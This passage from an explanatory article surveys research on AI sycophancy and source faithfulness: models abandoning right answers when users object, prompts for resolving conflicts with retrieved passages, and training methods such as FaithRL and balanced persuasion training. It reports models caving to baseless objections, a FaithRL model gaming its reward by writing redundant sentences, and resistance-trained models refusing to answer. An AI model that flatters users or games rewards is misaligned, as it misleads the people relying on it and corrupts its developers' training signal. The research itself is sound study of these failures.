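A user who starts again can also leave out the correction and just repeat the question, so that neither the first answer nor the correction influences the new one. This can help if the first answer was a slip, as it may have been with "seventeen", but a model that learned the wrong fact will probably repeat it. Discarding answers the model has already given forces it to give a different one, but that makes sense only when someone knows the earlier answers were wrong.

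Letting the model reason at greater length can help without hiding anything from it. Lee recorded a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could write a reply of limited length before giving its final answer. The table gives percentages, except for the change in accuracy, which is in percentage points.

| Model and test | Reply limit (tokens) | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
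|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4 | 12.3 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6 | 43.2 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0 | 21.8 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6 | 43.1 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 3.6 | 21.3 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 3.6 | 49.6 | +3.9 |

The objection contained no information about the question, so the additional corrections must have come from the model's own reasoning. Accuracy fell little or not at all in these three comparisons, but the effect depends on how often the model is right to begin with. At the rates in the second row, an objection raises accuracy only if the model starts below 76%. Qwen3-4B started at 66%. OLMo 2 7B started at 76.6% on the science questions of ARC, and its accuracy fell by 1.2 points even with long replies, although the drop could be due to chance.

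Lee also tried to stop Qwen3-4B from abandoning right answers by adding a direction to its internal activity. Lee calculated this direction from the difference between cases where the model kept a right answer and cases where it abandoned one. The intervention made the model less likely to change its answers, whether they were right or wrong. The share of right answers abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy did not change.

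These tests made the model answer immediately, without any reasoning. In a separate analysis, internal activity that predicted whether a model would correct a wrong answer also helped to predict whether it would abandon a right one, but only when its replies were short, not when it had room to reason. Some of the trade-off between resisting and accepting objections may therefore come from limiting the model's reasoning.

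### Making the model state the conflict

A model can also write down the disagreement before deciding what to believe. In May 2026, Chen, Qian and colleagues, in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026), tested a prompt with five steps, which they call context-driven decomposition:

1. Give the answer that the retrieved text supports.
2. Give the answer from the model's own knowledge.
3. Compare the two.
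4. If they conflict, find the statement responsible and judge whether it violates established facts.
5. Resolve the conflict and answer.

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 2,250 questions, each with an accurate passage and again with an altered one. The method raised accuracy with altered passages from 63.0% to 78.1%, but lowered accuracy with accurate passages from 84.9% to 67.2%. At those rates, it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 54% of the passages are false. Few search systems return false passages that often, so using the method on every question would usually lower overall accuracy.

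A selective version used the five steps only when a separate prompt detected a strong contradiction, which happened for 30% of the altered passages. Its accuracy on the altered passages was 68.5%. Using the five steps on a random 30% would have given about 67.5%, so the detector added very little.

A simpler instruction to use the passage but override it when it conflicts with established facts gave much of the same benefit, raising accuracy with altered passages to 73.5%. The full method was clearly better only when the alteration swapped a name or introduced a direct contradiction, where there was one false statement to find. It gained little when the alteration changed a date or added distracting evidence.

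The results are harder to interpret because Gemini's own knowledge can't account for its 78.1% accuracy with altered passages. Without any passage, it got only 44.7% of the questions right. Chen and colleagues suggest that many altered passages still contained evidence for the right answer, and that the scoring may have credited hedged replies. The model could also already see the passage when it gave its "own" answer in step 2, which could have influenced that answer.

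The written comparison also does not necessarily determine the answer. When the researchers inserted a statement that no conflict existed and that the model would trust the passage, Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%. The same insertion hardly affected three Claude models, although the five steps had improved their accuracy by 2 to 5 points. What these models wrote about resolving the conflict may have had little effect on their final answers.

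### Training a model to follow its source

Training changes the model itself, so it doesn't have to be reapplied to every question as prompts and decoding methods do. DPO made Tulu 3's summaries less faithful, but it can also make a model more faithful if developers mark answers that follow the document as preferred and answers from the model's memory as rejected. Context-DPO applies preference training to faithfulness. Such training doesn't always succeed. When Zahraei and colleagues tried it with Tulu 3 8B, the model's FaithGap widened.

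If the preferred response in the training data always follows the document, training doesn't teach the model to reject false documents. That suits summarising but is risky for a system that answers questions from whatever a search returns.

Reinforcement learning can have a similar gap, and rewarding only the final answer creates another. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (February 2026), Nie, Deng and colleagues studied small models that reason before answering. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gave faithful answers to 67.4% of questions about news articles, but only 6% of its reasoning texts were faithful in every sentence. When training rewarded correct answers alone, the answers became more faithful and the reasoning less so, because a right answer received the full reward even if the model had misread the article while reasoning.

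FaithRL has a separate checker mark each sentence of the reasoning as faithful or unfaithful. If the final answer is wrong, all of the reasoning gets a penalty. If it is right, faithful sentences get a reward and unfaithful ones a penalty. The system also cuts the reasoning off at an unfaithful sentence and has the model write a new continuation from that point, so that training can compare the two continuations.

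On average across five question-answering datasets, this raised the share of faithful answers from 66.2% to 79.8% in the 1.5-billion-weight model. Its accuracy score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, rose from 44.9 to 62.3. Qwen3-1.7B was already faithful 90.1% of the time and improved only to 91.5%. The new attempts from the cut-off point mattered most. Without them, the smaller model's answers were faithful only 67.2% of the time, one percentage point more than before training.

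The checker counts a sentence as faithful if it repeats something from the document, even if it contributes nothing, so during training the models learned to get rewards by writing redundant sentences. Nie and colleagues had to add penalties for repetition. FaithRL's training questions came with documents containing the evidence for the right answer, so they can teach a model to read carefully but not when to distrust a document.

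### Training in both directions

Training against sycophancy can bias a model toward rejecting users' suggestions, even correct ones. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) pairs each ordinary question with a version in which the user suggests a wrong answer, such as 2 + 2 = 5. The user's suggestion is wrong in every pair, so a model could do well in this training by ignoring suggestions altogether.

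Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tested what happens when training covers one direction or both. Two small models discussed trivia questions, with prompts to persuade, accept or resist. At each turn they produced several alternative replies, which made a tree of possible conversations. Each reply got the score

$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y'} s(y')$$

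where $\text{correct}(y)$ is 1 if the reply $y$ gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers the replies $y'$ that directly follow it. A reply therefore scores well if it is right or leads to right answers later. From two alternatives at the same point, the one with the higher score became the preferred response for DPO.

The researchers trained separate models on examples of resisting wrong answers, examples of accepting right ones, and an equal mix of both. They tested the models on new dialogues in which the other speaker was wrong half the time. The table gives the percentages of right answers the models kept and wrong answers they corrected.

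| Training | Llama 3.1 70B: right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Mistral 7B: right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 25.3 | 65.6 |
| Accepting only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 20.9 | 62.6 |
| Resisting only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 64.7 | 22.4 |
| Both | 80.4 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 59.2 |

Training only for resistance made both models far worse at accepting corrections. It didn't help Llama keep its right answers either, probably because in some training runs the model learned to refuse to answer. Balanced training made Llama better at both keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones. With the same training, Mistral kept twice as many right answers but corrected slightly fewer wrong ones, though that drop was about as large as the variation between runs.

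A test with misinformation alone would have wrongly favoured training only for resistance, even though the model trained that way corrected just 13.7% of its mistakes. In conversations where another model argued for a falsehood, the untrained Llama 70B adopted it 60.8% of the time, compared with 22.7% after balanced training and 15.1% after training only for resistance.

Later studies have also tried to train models to resist misleading input while accepting valid corrections, but with different methods. He et al. mention reflective tuning and reinforcement learning.

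Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined how the balanced version of Llama 3.1 8B decided whether to change its answer. The probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the alternative were enough to predict its decision 96% of the time. Whether the alternative was correct had no significant additional effect. The training had apparently taught the model to choose whichever answer it already gave a higher probability.

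This works well for trivia that a model partly knows, because it can often recognise a right answer that it failed to produce. It helps less when the model's knowledge is out of date. For example, if its training data make Tokyo seem the more plausible site of the latest Summer Olympics, the model could still reject an accurate report that names Paris.
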